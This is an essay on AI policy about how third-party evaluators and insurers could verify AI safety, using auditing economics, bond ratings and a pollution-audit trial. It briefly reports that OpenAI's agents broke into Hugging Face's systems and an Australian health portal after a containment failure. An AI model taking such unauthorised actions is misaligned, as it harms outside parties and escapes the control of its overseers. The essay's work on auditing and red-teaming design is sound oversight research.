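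The lawyer Gabriel Weil criticises the idea in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), an essay on AI Frontiers, a site for debate about AI policy. He describes the three measures in this table as they stood in July. The table also includes a later report on the FRONTIER Act.

| Measure | What it does | Latest state |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House | The July version would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers | Revised since July; not law by December 4, 2026 |
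| SB 813, California | Would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of an accredited organisation | Failed in the 2026 session |
| AI law, Connecticut | Lets a state department approve up to five organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without protecting it completely | Passed in spring 2026 as a pilot lasting several years |

The revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Virginia has told a state commission to study licensed verification.

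Weil's main objection is that developers would typically select and pay the organisation that certifies them. An organisation that needs their repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that shops around will find the most lenient one. Competition would therefore lower standards, though supporters expect it to raise them. A liability shield makes the problem worse because a shielded developer gains nothing from precautions beyond those the certificate requires.

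According to Weil, supporters reply that the government can revoke the licence of an organisation that passes everybody. Weil answers that this takes officials who can second-guess technical judgments and stand up to powerful companies. A government with such officials would have little need to outsource the work.

An agency could check auditors' work without having the staff to audit a whole industry. It could catch a badly lenient auditor by repeating four randomly chosen audits out of 40. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar check by a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects the accountants of American public companies, with government approving its standards. Even this would need skilled people, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred worldwide work full-time on safety evaluation of the most capable AI systems.

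### Weil's case for insurers

Weil wants developers to carry liability insurance and the insurer to do the verification or hire an evaluator for it. The evaluator would then answer to a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong. An insurer that exaggerated the danger would lose the client to a cheaper rival. Weil would have government require the insurance, set the minimum coverage and check that insurers can pay claims. None of these tasks requires expertise in AI.

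Suppose an evaluator reports that the hotel vendor has a 4 percent yearly chance of a large claim, when the true chance is 8 percent. At an average cost of $3 million per claim, the insurer would pay on average $120,000 a year more than it planned for. An evaluator working for the vendor would have only its $15,000 fee, future work and some reputation at stake, and the mistake might even help it keep the client.

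Insurers can also drift in the way Weil fears, because a vendor can shop for a lenient insurer just as it can for a lenient evaluator. But the lenient insurer will eventually pay for its mistake, while a rating agency or certifier might never have to.

The insurer also wants the evaluator to measure losses that would lead to claims under its policy, up to the policy's limit. It is not concerned with an agent that misleads guests in ways too small to sue over, and Weil accepts that it has no more at stake than a hired auditor in a catastrophe beyond what it could pay. Because the insurer has little reason to publish results that its rivals could use, Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. An insurer-paid evaluation could then inform the public as well as the policyholder. Otherwise, the public might learn less from it than it will from METR's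 work at Anthropic.

Brundage and colleagues call insurers natural buyers of audits because insurers have strong financial reasons to want accurate results. But the paper recommends no particular way of paying auditors, since there is little evidence on the alternatives. Its 48 authors include Weil, Ball, a member of Fathom and two people from AIUC, who would probably have had trouble agreeing on a payment method.

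### Evidence from bonds, electrical goods, cars and factories

Weil, like Zeltser, points to the credit-rating agencies before 2008 and adds that borrowers shopped for the agency that would rate their bonds most generously.

An older case isolates the effect of payment more clearly. In the early 1970s the rating agency Moody's charged borrowers, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. S&P switched to charging borrowers in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterwards. The increase came among bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had more reason to please the borrower. The study can't show which ratings were more accurate, but the pattern is hard to explain without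 the fees.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods and many other products, is a harder case for Weil's argument. The fire insurers who founded it had to pay when faulty wiring burned a building down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and people still widely trust its mark. Supporters of licensing cite this as proof that a company can pay its own certifier without corrupting it. Weil replies that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers, and that it stays honest now because a faulty toaster might burn the person who bought it. Buyers therefore want a real test, so manufacturers do too. But much of the harm from advanced AI would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer, such as the victims of a cyberattack by a model that nobody controls.

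If Weil is right about this, the best arrangement depends on who is harmed. The hotel chain buys the vendor's agent and would pay for many of the agent's false promises, so it has good reason to reject a worthless certificate. For that kind of loss, an evaluator paid by the vendor might work well enough. It might not for harm to guests with allergies, who have no such influence over the vendor.

Regulation supports UL as well as customer demand. American workplace rules require many kinds of equipment to have approval from a laboratory that the federal safety agency recognises, such as UL. Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory. This arrangement has lasted for decades and is close to what supporters of licensing want for AI. But the laboratories test against detailed published standards, and wiring faults change little from year to year. Evaluators of AI agents don't have those advantages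 yet.

Weil offers the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the car insurers' crash-testing body, as the better model because insurers pay for crashes and want to know which cars are dangerous. The institute's structure also gives it protections that an AI insurer might not be able to copy. It rates carmakers, while its funders mostly insure drivers, so a carmaker with a bad rating can't punish the institute by moving its insurance elsewhere. Many insurers share the cost, and none of them has to worry that a rival will use the results without paying. Anyone can also buy a car and crash it, whereas an evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine the training of an unreleased AI model.

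A group of AI insurers could copy the institute by jointly paying a laboratory to test the best-known customer-service agents on sale and publish the scores. The scores would help a hotel chain choose among vendors, but they would be less useful for judging how a vendor had connected its agent to the chain's refund system.

The most direct evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution, and the factories chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to try something else. They took 473 factories and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. Under these rules:

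- each factory got an auditor by random assignment;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements; and
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories they audited also polluted less. The average reduction was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and came mostly from the worst polluters.

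The experiment is much stronger evidence than the history of UL or the rating agencies because factories were assigned to the new rules at random. It is less clear which rule caused the improvement, since they were all introduced together. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally removed their reason to please the factory, and the repeat measurements gave them a reason to fear being caught. An AI insurer that paid evaluators but never checked their work would copy only part of the experiment.

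The trial also involved no insurers. It supports having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor, which could be an insurer, a fund or a regulator.

AI would be harder to audit this way than factory chimneys. An engineer can take a second reading from a chimney a few weeks later and expect a similar result. An AI agent may be running on a new model by then, so anyone checking an evaluator's work needs access to the version the evaluator tested. Random assignment also requires enough competent evaluators, and METR and Apollo had at most a few dozen staff each when Brundage and colleagues wrote. A developer might reasonably object to opening its systems to a randomly assigned firm.

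### A common fund or a public evaluator

An industry fund could still use much of the Gujarat design. Developers would pay a levy, and the fund would assign and pay the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could support a big increase in auditing. If developers had $100 billion in combined yearly revenue, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million. That is somewhat more than the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which they say has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff.

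If the developers appointed the fund's board, they would collectively be choosing their own evaluators again. Each might welcome close examination of a competitor, but all would benefit from lenient standards. An independent board could more easily resist pressure to relax its standards if the levy were compulsory, because a developer unhappy with its evaluator couldn't stop paying.

Government can go further by employing the evaluators itself. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't need a developer's fees, and it can draw on secret information about weapons or hacking that a private firm wouldn't have. But unless a law compels developers to open their systems, it depends on their voluntary cooperation as much as METR does. Governments have also published little about their evaluations, and customers and insurers can't use results that are withheld from them. Brundage and colleagues note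 that the institute has disclosed more than most, though still a limited amount.

The two approaches could be used for different tests. A public body would make sense for tests that involve secrets or the gravest dangers. An insurer or a fund would be better placed to arrange tests of thousands of ordinary products, including the hotel agent.

### Who bears the cost when the insurer pays

An insurer that pays for a $15,000 test will try to recover the money through the premium. If it adds only the cost of the test, the hotel vendor pays $15,000 more. If it treats the test like a claim, and sets aside 60 percent of each premium for claims, the premium rises by $25,000. The vendor might then pass part of the increase on to the hotel chain through higher prices.

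The insurer can't always recover the full cost of testing, because some applicants will take the test and then buy elsewhere. If only one tested applicant in three signs a policy, the insurer spends $45,000 on tests for every client it gains, and those clients have to cover the cost of testing the applicants who left. To keep its price competitive, the insurer may absorb part of the cost, order a cheaper test, or skip testing for all but the largest policies.

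An insurer may therefore prefer to choose the evaluator and let the applicant pay. The vendor would probably have paid most of the cost anyway. Honesty depends less on who pays than on whether the vendor can replace the evaluator, reduce the fee after a bad result or decide which findings the insurer sees. An arrangement for the hotel vendor might work like this.

| Decision | Terms |
|---|---|
| Selection | The insurer names three evaluators and draws one by lot |
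| Payment | The vendor deposits a fixed $15,000 before the test begins |
| Access | The evaluator tests the version that guests will use, including its refund tool |
| Results | The evaluator sends the same report to the vendor and the insurer at the same time |
| Publication | The hotel chain gets a summary; the vendor may show the full report to other insurers |

If the test went badly, the vendor could still apply to another insurer without disclosing the result. Insurers should therefore also require applicants to disclose every outside test of the agent in the past two years, including unfinished ones, and the policy should let the insurer refuse a claim if the vendor deliberately hid one. A vendor that tried five evaluators and passed with only one would then have to disclose the four failures too.

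## Would the threat of lost work keep AI evaluators honest?

Choosing the hotel vendor's evaluator by lot and fixing the fee in advance removes the evaluator's reason to please the vendor, but the evaluator can still save money by doing less work. Trout and colleagues point out that an AI agent may refuse an improper request in the first message and give in by the tenth. A careful red-teamer would therefore hold hundreds of long conversations with the hotel agent, but a lazy one could send 400 single messages, get no improper refunds, and write a report that looks just as thorough.

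Cyber insurers deter poor investigations mainly by no longer giving work to firms that disappoint them. An AI insurer could set up a panel of evaluators and make the same threat. The threat will work only if the evaluator has enough future profit at stake and faces a real chance of losing it.

### A model of repeated work

This model is an illustration with invented figures. An evaluator charges an insurer $400,000 to test a widely sold AI agent. Careful work costs the evaluator $350,000, and shallow work costs $250,000. Four quantities matter:

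- *m* is the evaluator's margin on a careful job, here $50,000.
- *c* is what it saves by working shallowly, here $100,000.
- *p* is the chance that the insurer catches a shallow job, after which it never hires the evaluator again.
- *d* is the value today of one dollar of profit from the next job. It is less than 1 because the next job is some time away and may never come.

An evaluator that keeps working carefully can look forward to future profits worth dm + d²m + d³m and so on, which adds up to dm/(1 − d). A shallow job earns it an extra *c* but puts that whole sum at risk with probability *p*. Careful work pays if

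p ≥ c(1 − d)/(dm)

If *d* is 0.95, the future jobs are worth $950,000 today, and the insurer needs to catch about 11 percent of shallow jobs. If *d* is 0.6, they are worth only $75,000, which is less than the $100,000 the evaluator saves by cutting corners, so it would cut corners even if it were certain to lose the client.

Hard bargaining weakens the threat of lost work, as it does with cyber response firms. If the insurer negotiates a 7.5 percent discount, to $370,000, the evaluator's margin falls by 60 percent, to $20,000, and the insurer has to catch about 26 percent of shallow jobs for the threat to work. The 30 percent discount that cyber insurers typically get would leave the evaluator losing $70,000 on every careful job.

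The percentages depend only on the ratio of *c* to *m*, so they also apply to the hotel vendor's $15,000 test if the evaluator makes a $2,000 profit on careful work and could save $4,000 by being lazy.

### A margin worth losing

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when sellers will keep promises that no court enforces. They assumed that firms care only about money, and that a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period. Even then, ordinary competition leads to cheating, because it drives the price down to the cost of good work. An honest firm then makes no profit on future sales, so it gives up nothing by losing its customers. Customers who understand this will pay only for the quality they can check before they buy. To get anything better, they have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection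 money".

AI evaluators can escape the consequences of cheating more easily than the firms in Klein and Leffler's model, which can't return under a new name and whose customers all hear about the cheating. Klein and Leffler note that the price premium has to be higher when customers communicate less well.

A generous margin attracts competitors. In the model, they spend the extra profit on things that would be worthless if customers left, such as advertising, so they would lose the value of that spending if bad behaviour drove customers away. An AI evaluator might similarly build testing software around one insurer's requirements. But that would leave it vulnerable to the insurer. Woods and Böhme observe that an opportunistic buyer can gradually cut the prices it pays a supplier once the supplier would find it costly to switch to other work.

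A deposit is a simpler form of collateral. The evaluator leaves money with a third party and forfeits it if the insurer proves that a job was shallow. With *d* at 0.6 and a 20 percent chance of detection, a deposit of $425,000 would be enough to make careful work more profitable than shallow work. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small nonprofit probably couldn't.

The threat also fails if both sides know which job will be the last. The evaluator has no reason to do that job well, so the insurer won't pay a premium for it. The evaluator then has no future premium to lose by doing the previous job badly, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. Klein and Leffler found that a premium can still keep quality up if the end date is uncertain. An insurer should therefore avoid two-year panel contracts with no chance of renewal, or hold back part of the final fee for a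 year.

Economists disagree about how well reputation works. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, argue that it keeps credit ratings sound even when borrowers pay for them. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found in a model that it disciplines an agency only if enough of the agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once those products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings when its reputation is good enough. They found some support for this in the rising share of subprime mortgage securities that the three main agencies rated AAA. The earlier comparison of S&P and Moody's also suggests that reputation alone was too weak. An insurer shouldn't exempt its most admired evaluators from checks, because they may be the most able to exploit their reputation.

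### Finding out about shallow work

Claims will rarely reveal that an evaluator's work was shallow. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an agent has a serious flaw that a shallow test missed and a careful one would have found. The flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing a claim during the policy. Investigators then have a 50 percent chance of tracing the claim to the flaw, and the insurer has a 70 percent chance of concluding that the evaluator should have found it. Together, these give the insurer about a 1 percent chance of catching the shallow work, a tenth of what it needs. The 50 percent may be too high, because cyber insurers rarely see a written forensic report.

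Delay weakens the threat further. If the insurer takes two years to discover a shallow job and the evaluator does eight more jobs in that time, the insurer has to catch 16 percent of shallow jobs to deter them, instead of 11 percent.

The insurer therefore has to look for shallow jobs, most directly by back-checking a sample of the evaluator's work with a second, independent test. Suppose a back-check repeats part of a job, costs $200,000 and exposes a shallow job 80 percent of the time. This table shows how many jobs the insurer must back-check at different margins if *d* is 0.95 and claims expose another 1 percent of shallow jobs.

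| Evaluator's margin per job | Detection needed | Jobs to back-check | Back-check cost, averaged over all jobs | Margin plus back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 11% | 12% | $24,000 | $74,000 |
| $36,000 | 15% | 17% | $34,000 | $70,000 |
| $20,000 | 26% | 32% | $64,000 | $84,000 |
| $10,000 | 53% | 65% | $130,000 | $140,000 |

An insurer that bargains an evaluator's margin down from $50,000 to $20,000 saves $30,000 on each job, but must then spend $40,000 more on back-checks or get shallow tests.

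Taylor and Wiggins (1997) describe two ways for a manufacturer to get good parts. It can invite bids from many suppliers, order in bulk and inspect what arrives, or it can deal with a few suppliers for years, order small batches and skip the inspection. The second way works when the manufacturer soon notices bad parts. An AI insurer would also have few suppliers, in its case evaluators, but it may never notice a bad test, so it has to pay for both the long relationship and the inspection.

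The insurer will also be tempted to skip back-checks once evaluators seem to be behaving. In *inspection games*, which are models of a worker who may cheat and an inspector who may check, harsher punishment can reduce checking without reducing cheating. Suppose catching a shallow job is worth $1 million to the insurer, and a back-check costs $200,000 and catches 80 percent of shallow jobs. Back-checks then pay for themselves only if at least a quarter of jobs are shallow. If the insurer makes the punishment harsher, evaluators fear each check more, so the insurer can check less often, and about a quarter of jobs are still shallow. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same pattern in a game between an AI system and its auditor and calls it the "paradox of penalties". Researchers have debated whether it holds when the same parties meet repeatedly, as they would on a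 panel. The insurer can avoid the problem by writing a fixed rate of back-checks into the panel contract and letting someone else draw the sample.

Another option is to pay evaluators for each flaw they find. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares two ways for a government to pay private regulators of AI companies. One is a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. The other is a payment to every regulator, which the government takes back if it discovers wrongdoing at a company that regulator was responsible for. Bounties encourage regulators to build good detection tools while unsafe behaviour is common, but they pay nothing once companies behave well. Paying a bounty for each flaw in the hotel agent would also produce a long list of trivial flaws. A fee that the insurer can reclaim seems better suited to a panel.

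### Enough work and enough evaluators

The value of *d* depends largely on how often an evaluator gets a job. Suppose an evaluator values a dollar of profit next year at 82 cents today, allowing for interest and for the chance that the insurer stops buying tests. If *c* is still twice *m*, the insurer would need the following detection rates.

| Jobs per evaluator | *d* | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
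| 40 a year | 0.995 | 1% |
| Four a year | 0.95 | 11% |
| One a year | 0.82 | 44% |
| One every two and a half years | 0.6 | Cannot deter |

An insurer that orders 20 large tests a year could divide them among five evaluators or among 20. The larger panel would be more open to newcomers, but each evaluator would have much less work to lose.

Few insurers have that much work to offer yet, because little affirmative AI cover is on sale, but the market is growing. The cyber insurer Cowbell plans to sell a separate AI liability policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Growth strengthens the threat, because an evaluator that expects more work next year has more to lose. But nobody will order a $400,000 test for a small business, so the steady panel work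 is more likely to be cheap tests of ordinary agents like the hotel vendor's, unless insurers automate those tests first.

The threat is also weaker because skilled evaluators are scarce. The margin *m* has to be measured against what the evaluator's staff could earn elsewhere. An evaluator with a waiting list of other clients would lose almost nothing if the insurer dropped it, however well the insurer pays.

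An insurer with only three competent evaluators to choose from will also hesitate to drop one. It might suspend the evaluator instead, but a suspension of four jobs would cost the evaluator only about $176,000, so the insurer would need to catch 57 percent of shallow work for the threat to work. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to do some of the auditing, which would make evaluators easier to replace. The inspection company LRQA has joined the firms that work with the AIUC-1 standard, but someone who can audit a company's records can't necessarily test its AI agent by attacking it.

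Rules on independence also weaken the threat. In other fields, an auditor's independence may be in doubt if a single client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of its annual fees, and Brundage and colleagues think the limit may have to be higher for auditors of the most advanced AI. An evaluator that gets 10 percent of its fees from one insurer is fairly free of that insurer's influence, but it could also survive being dropped. The threat would be much stronger if other insurers learned why the evaluator had been dropped.

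An evaluator's other business can help keep it honest in the way Mathis and colleagues describe. Schellman, a large American accounting firm, sells security audits and certifications as well as AI red-teaming. A scandal over its AI tests could drive away customers of its other services, so it has more at stake than the fee for one test. But it might also hope to sell those services to the company it is testing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep their assurance work strictly apart from consulting.

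### Developers who can shut evaluators out

The developer can also withhold future work. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine unreleased models or training records, and may fear losing it after a harsh report. Suppose the developer's future cooperation is worth $2 million to the evaluator, and reporting a serious flaw carries a 10 percent risk of losing it. Reporting the flaw then costs the evaluator $200,000 on average. Hiding it carries an 11 percent risk of losing $950,000 of future work from the insurer, an average cost of about $105,000. The evaluator does better by hiding the flaw, even though the insurer's threat would have been enough to prevent mere laziness.

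An insurer can weaken the developer's hold over evaluators by making evaluator access a condition of cover. The developer would have to accept whichever evaluator the panel supplied, and refusing one after a bad report would raise its premium or end its policy. Trout and colleagues recommend meaningfully lower premiums for applicants that grant evaluators deeper access. Neither approach has much effect on a developer that can manage without insurance.

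Evaluators of the hotel agent depend less on the developer, because they can rent the same model the vendor uses. But the developer's terms of use may forbid attacks on the model, and the developer could suspend an evaluator's account for red-teaming. Brundage and colleagues urge developers to promise not to retaliate against researchers who test in good faith. The vendor can't make that promise on the developer's behalf, so the insurer would have to get it from the developer before the test.

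The threat of lost work is also harder to apply to nonprofits such as METR and Transluce. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, so it earns no margin there that an insurer could take away. Klein and Leffler's model also assumes that nobody values honesty for its own sake, which is a poor description of many people who choose to work at a safety nonprofit. If doing shoddy work would trouble the staff more than $100,000 would please them, the insurer doesn't need a threat to keep them honest. They may still do a poor test because they are short of people or time, and a back-check would reveal that. Their donors would probably care more about the back-check's result than the staff would about losing one insurer's business.

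### What the insurer wants from a test

An evaluator that fears losing work from an insurer will try to give the insurer what it wants, which may not be a thorough test. Woods and Böhme warn that cyber insurers may already reward cost-cutting over quality.

AI insurers have a further reason to economise on testing, because they don't pay for all the harm. Suppose a thorough test costs $100,000 more than a quick one and prevents $300,000 of expected harm. The insurer would pay for only $80,000 of that harm, because the rest is above the policy limit or falls on people who never sue. It will therefore order the quick test. The $300,000 of expected harm won't be prevented, even if the evaluator carries out the quick test honestly and keeps its place on the panel.

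Insurers may also prefer a reassuring report. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, they sell specialty policies to major AI companies partly to calm regulators and investors, since a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it. A severe test result would make such a policy hard to sell.

Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) faces the same temptation, because it both certifies agents and sells cover. Its press release *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) says that testing "proved the robustness" of the product. This isn't evidence that the tests were lax. But an underwriter who gets a bonus for this year's sales may have changed jobs before the claims arrive, and evaluators will notice which reports that underwriter likes.

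Dropping an evaluator can be expensive for the insurer too. If the evaluator had approved 30 current clients, the insurer might have to retest all of them, which would cost $6 million at $200,000 each. The insurer might instead say nothing and send the evaluator less work next year, which would leave other insurers relying on the same poor tests.

For these reasons, the people who sell policies shouldn't control the back-checks. A reinsurer would be a better choice because it shares in the losses of many insurers and can compare evaluators across them. But it also wants to keep those insurers as customers, so the panel contract should fix the rate of back-checks in advance and require that the results go to the reinsurer and the insurer at the same time.

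### A procedure for the panel

No AI insurer appears to have announced a panel of evaluators with all of these steps, though most of the steps have some precedent.

| Step | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Closest practice so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test with planted flaws | The insurer can't judge skill from a report | Building new flawed agents for each round | AIUC accredits auditors |
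| Random assignment | Underwriters and clients favour lenient evaluators | Some evaluators get jobs that suit them badly | The Gujarat pollution trial |
| Back-checks | Claims expose too little shallow work | Paying for part of the work twice | The Gujarat trial |
| Recorded predictions | Vague reports can never be wrong | Collecting figures from clients afterwards | Forecasts used in pricing, seldom published |
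| Appeals | Honest evaluators lose work through bad luck | Arbitrators' fees and delay | Arbitration proposed for AI audits |
| Published removals | A dropped evaluator moves to another insurer | Lawsuits, and fewer firms willing to join | Cyber insurers drop firms quietly |

For the entry test, the insurer could build a copy of an agent like the hotel vendor's and hide ten flaws in it, such as one that lets a guest who claims to be a manager bypass the refund limit. Suppose a good evaluator has an 80 percent chance of finding each flaw and a weak one 30 percent. If evaluators had to find at least six flaws to pass, about 97 percent of good ones and 5 percent of weak ones would do so. AIUC's accreditation already has a provisional stage, which Sensiba has reached. An insurer could similarly start provisional members of its panel on small jobs.

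Everyone tries hard in an entrance exam, so passing one shows skill but not habitual effort. The insurer could measure effort by later sending evaluators another flawed agent under an invented company's name, as shops send mystery customers to their own branches. It would need to disguise the agent well and tell new evaluators that some jobs will be fake.

Random assignment should cover only evaluators who have the right skills and no financial ties to the applicant. If all of them had equal chances, excellent work would earn no more than adequate work. The insurer could give evaluators with better records a better chance of being assigned, as long as those records are based on back-checks rather than underwriters' opinions.

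A back-check requires the vendor to preserve the agent as it was first tested, including its instructions, tools and model version. The second evaluator shouldn't see the first one's findings until it has finished. Two careful teams can still find different flaws, because a model's answers vary and testers have different ideas. The insurer should therefore compare the logs of what each team tried as well as the results. It can then see, for example, whether the first team sent only single messages when the contract called for long conversations. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeating audits with equal access and measuring how often auditors given the same evidence reach the same conclusion.

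An evaluator that records its predictions before the policy starts can't revise them after seeing the results. It might predict that each of 50 agents has a 4 percent chance of a large claim each year, for an expected total of two claims a year. If the true chance were 8 percent, the insurer would still see two claims or fewer in about 23 percent of years. Everyday errors are more frequent than large claims, so they are more useful for judging evaluators. The hotel agent's evaluator could predict the number of wrong answers per 1,000 in a later sample of the agent's conversations.

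The insurer could pay a bonus for accurate predictions. In a survey of incomplete contracts, the economist MacLeod found that performance pay often works better than repeat business alone. The bonus must treat overestimates and underestimates of risk alike, or the evaluator will learn to exaggerate the danger or play it down.

Appeals protect evaluators and also help the insurer deter shallow work. Suppose an honest evaluator has a 2 percent chance per job of losing its place on the panel through a mistaken back-check. Its future on the panel is then worth less, so the insurer has to catch about 17 percent of shallow jobs, instead of 11 percent, to deter shallow work. An outside arbitrator with access to both teams' logs could correct some of these mistakes before a removal takes effect. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes between AI companies and their auditors, and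 the same arbitrators could probably hear evaluators' appeals too.

Finally, the insurer should publish each removal with its reasons and the names of the people who led the test. If they weren't named, they could start a new firm and apply again. Former employees of cyber forensics firms have often started new firms, though for legitimate reasons. Naming people may also improve their work. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits got better when the lead auditor had to sign them. Evaluators would have to agree to publication when they join, though a firm might still sue. An agreement among insurers to boycott a firm could violate competition law, so it is safer to publish the facts and let each insurer decide whether to use the firm.

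Small, frequent tests are the best place to try this. Suppose an insurer orders 200 tests a year of agents like the hotel vendor's and divides them equally among five evaluators. Each evaluator would have 40 tests a year to lose, so catching about 1 percent of shallow jobs would be enough to deter them. Ten back-checks a year at $7,500 each would catch about 4 percent and add $375 to the cost of each $15,000 test.

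## Insuring the largest AI developers

The hotel vendor buys insurance because a customer insists on it and because its own $3 million would not cover a serious mistake. Neither reason applies to the developer whose model it rents. Anthropic, for instance, raised about $81 billion by selling shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press, and could cover the losses from an invented refund policy thousands of times over. Threatening to withdraw cover for losses of that size would give an insurer little influence over it. But frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, could also cause a catastrophe that cost more than they and their insurers could pay together.

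### What developers hold, and what nobody sells them

Brokers said in an October 2026 article carried by Hindustan Times that the largest AI companies have the usual corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber cover. A year earlier, OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarises a Financial Times report. OpenAI was considering using investors' money to pay claims itself. Anthropic was already paying part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, Semafor reported.

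A company can also set up a captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only the company itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyberattacks, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. OpenAI had discussed setting one up but said it did not have one at the time. A captive is mostly a way of saving up for losses, so the parent company must cover any part of a claim that exceeds the captive's funds.

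Before its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes this passage, along with a warning that Anthropic may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Anthropic also doubted that the liability caps in its contracts would be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what its agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

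Companies selling shares have good reason to list every possible risk, since an investor may later sue over one they left out. Jay Ritter, an expert on such sales, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's filing is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But people who sell insurance agree with the filing that cover is scarce. In the Hindustan Times article, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would buy, and could afford, billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

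The table compares the available cover with some possible losses. Trout estimated the $20 billion ceiling from the largest insurance programmes that airlines and nuclear operators hold. The COVID-19 estimate comes from Weil, who thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $50 million | Munich Re's highest limit for errors by AI models |
| $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks in 2025 |
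| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
| $20 billion | The most cover that one company could plausibly buy for any risk |
| $1.1 trillion | The surplus capital behind all American property and casualty insurance |
| $16 trillion | Estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States |

Even existing policies may not pay for the worst events. Trout expects nearly all of them to exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Some AI-specific policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Nobody can fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer, so a black-box exclusion might leave a frontier developer with very little coverage.

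### Models that no customer buys

Customers create most of the demand for AI insurance, but they have no say over a model that a developer uses only internally, for instance to write code or run experiments. No customer signs a contract to use that model, so none asks for proof of insurance or a certificate.

An AI system can harm people who never agreed to use it. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI's agents broke into an AI company's systems and an Australian health data portal. Weil attributes the first break-in, the July attack on Hugging Face, to weakened safeguards and a failure of containment. An insurer that tested only the products on sale could easily miss both problems. It may also lack access to the strongest models, a concern Pocock raised about reinsurers when Anthropic restricted Mythos.

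Insurance could cover a developer's internal models if the law required the developer to be insured regardless of what it sold. Weil proposes yearly policies that cover all of a developer's operations. The insurer would reassess the risk for each new frontier training run, even if the developer had no plans to release the model.

Directors' and officers' insurance might put some pressure on AI developers without a new law. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that after a safety problem, an insurer could sometimes deny this cover if staff had already reported the problem internally under a voluntary industry agreement. Executives could then face lawsuits without the insurer's help. That might lead them to fix reported problems quickly, but they might also prefer that nobody report any.

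### Trout's test

Trout proposes a two-step test for whether insurance will reduce harm. The first step is to find out whether anything keeps an uninsured company from taking enough care. If nothing does, insurance can't improve matters and may make them worse through moral hazard. If something does, the second step is to ask whether the insurer's efforts to correct it would outweigh the moral hazard the policy creates.

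Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, so a conclusion in favour of insurance might benefit the company. But AIUC did not fund the research, and Trout opposes compulsory insurance for the smaller product failures that AIUC covers. Trout sees little need for government to step in on those failures because customers already punish a developer whose chatbot invents facts, and insurers are starting to offer cover.

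Trout was surprised to find it a fairly minor problem that developers may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages from a catastrophe, and so take too little care to prevent one. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have survived a $20 billion liability, though many start-ups, possibly including OpenAI and Anthropic, could not have. Anthropic has since become much richer. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is a guess about two people, but it fits Trout's broader argument that other pressures matter more.

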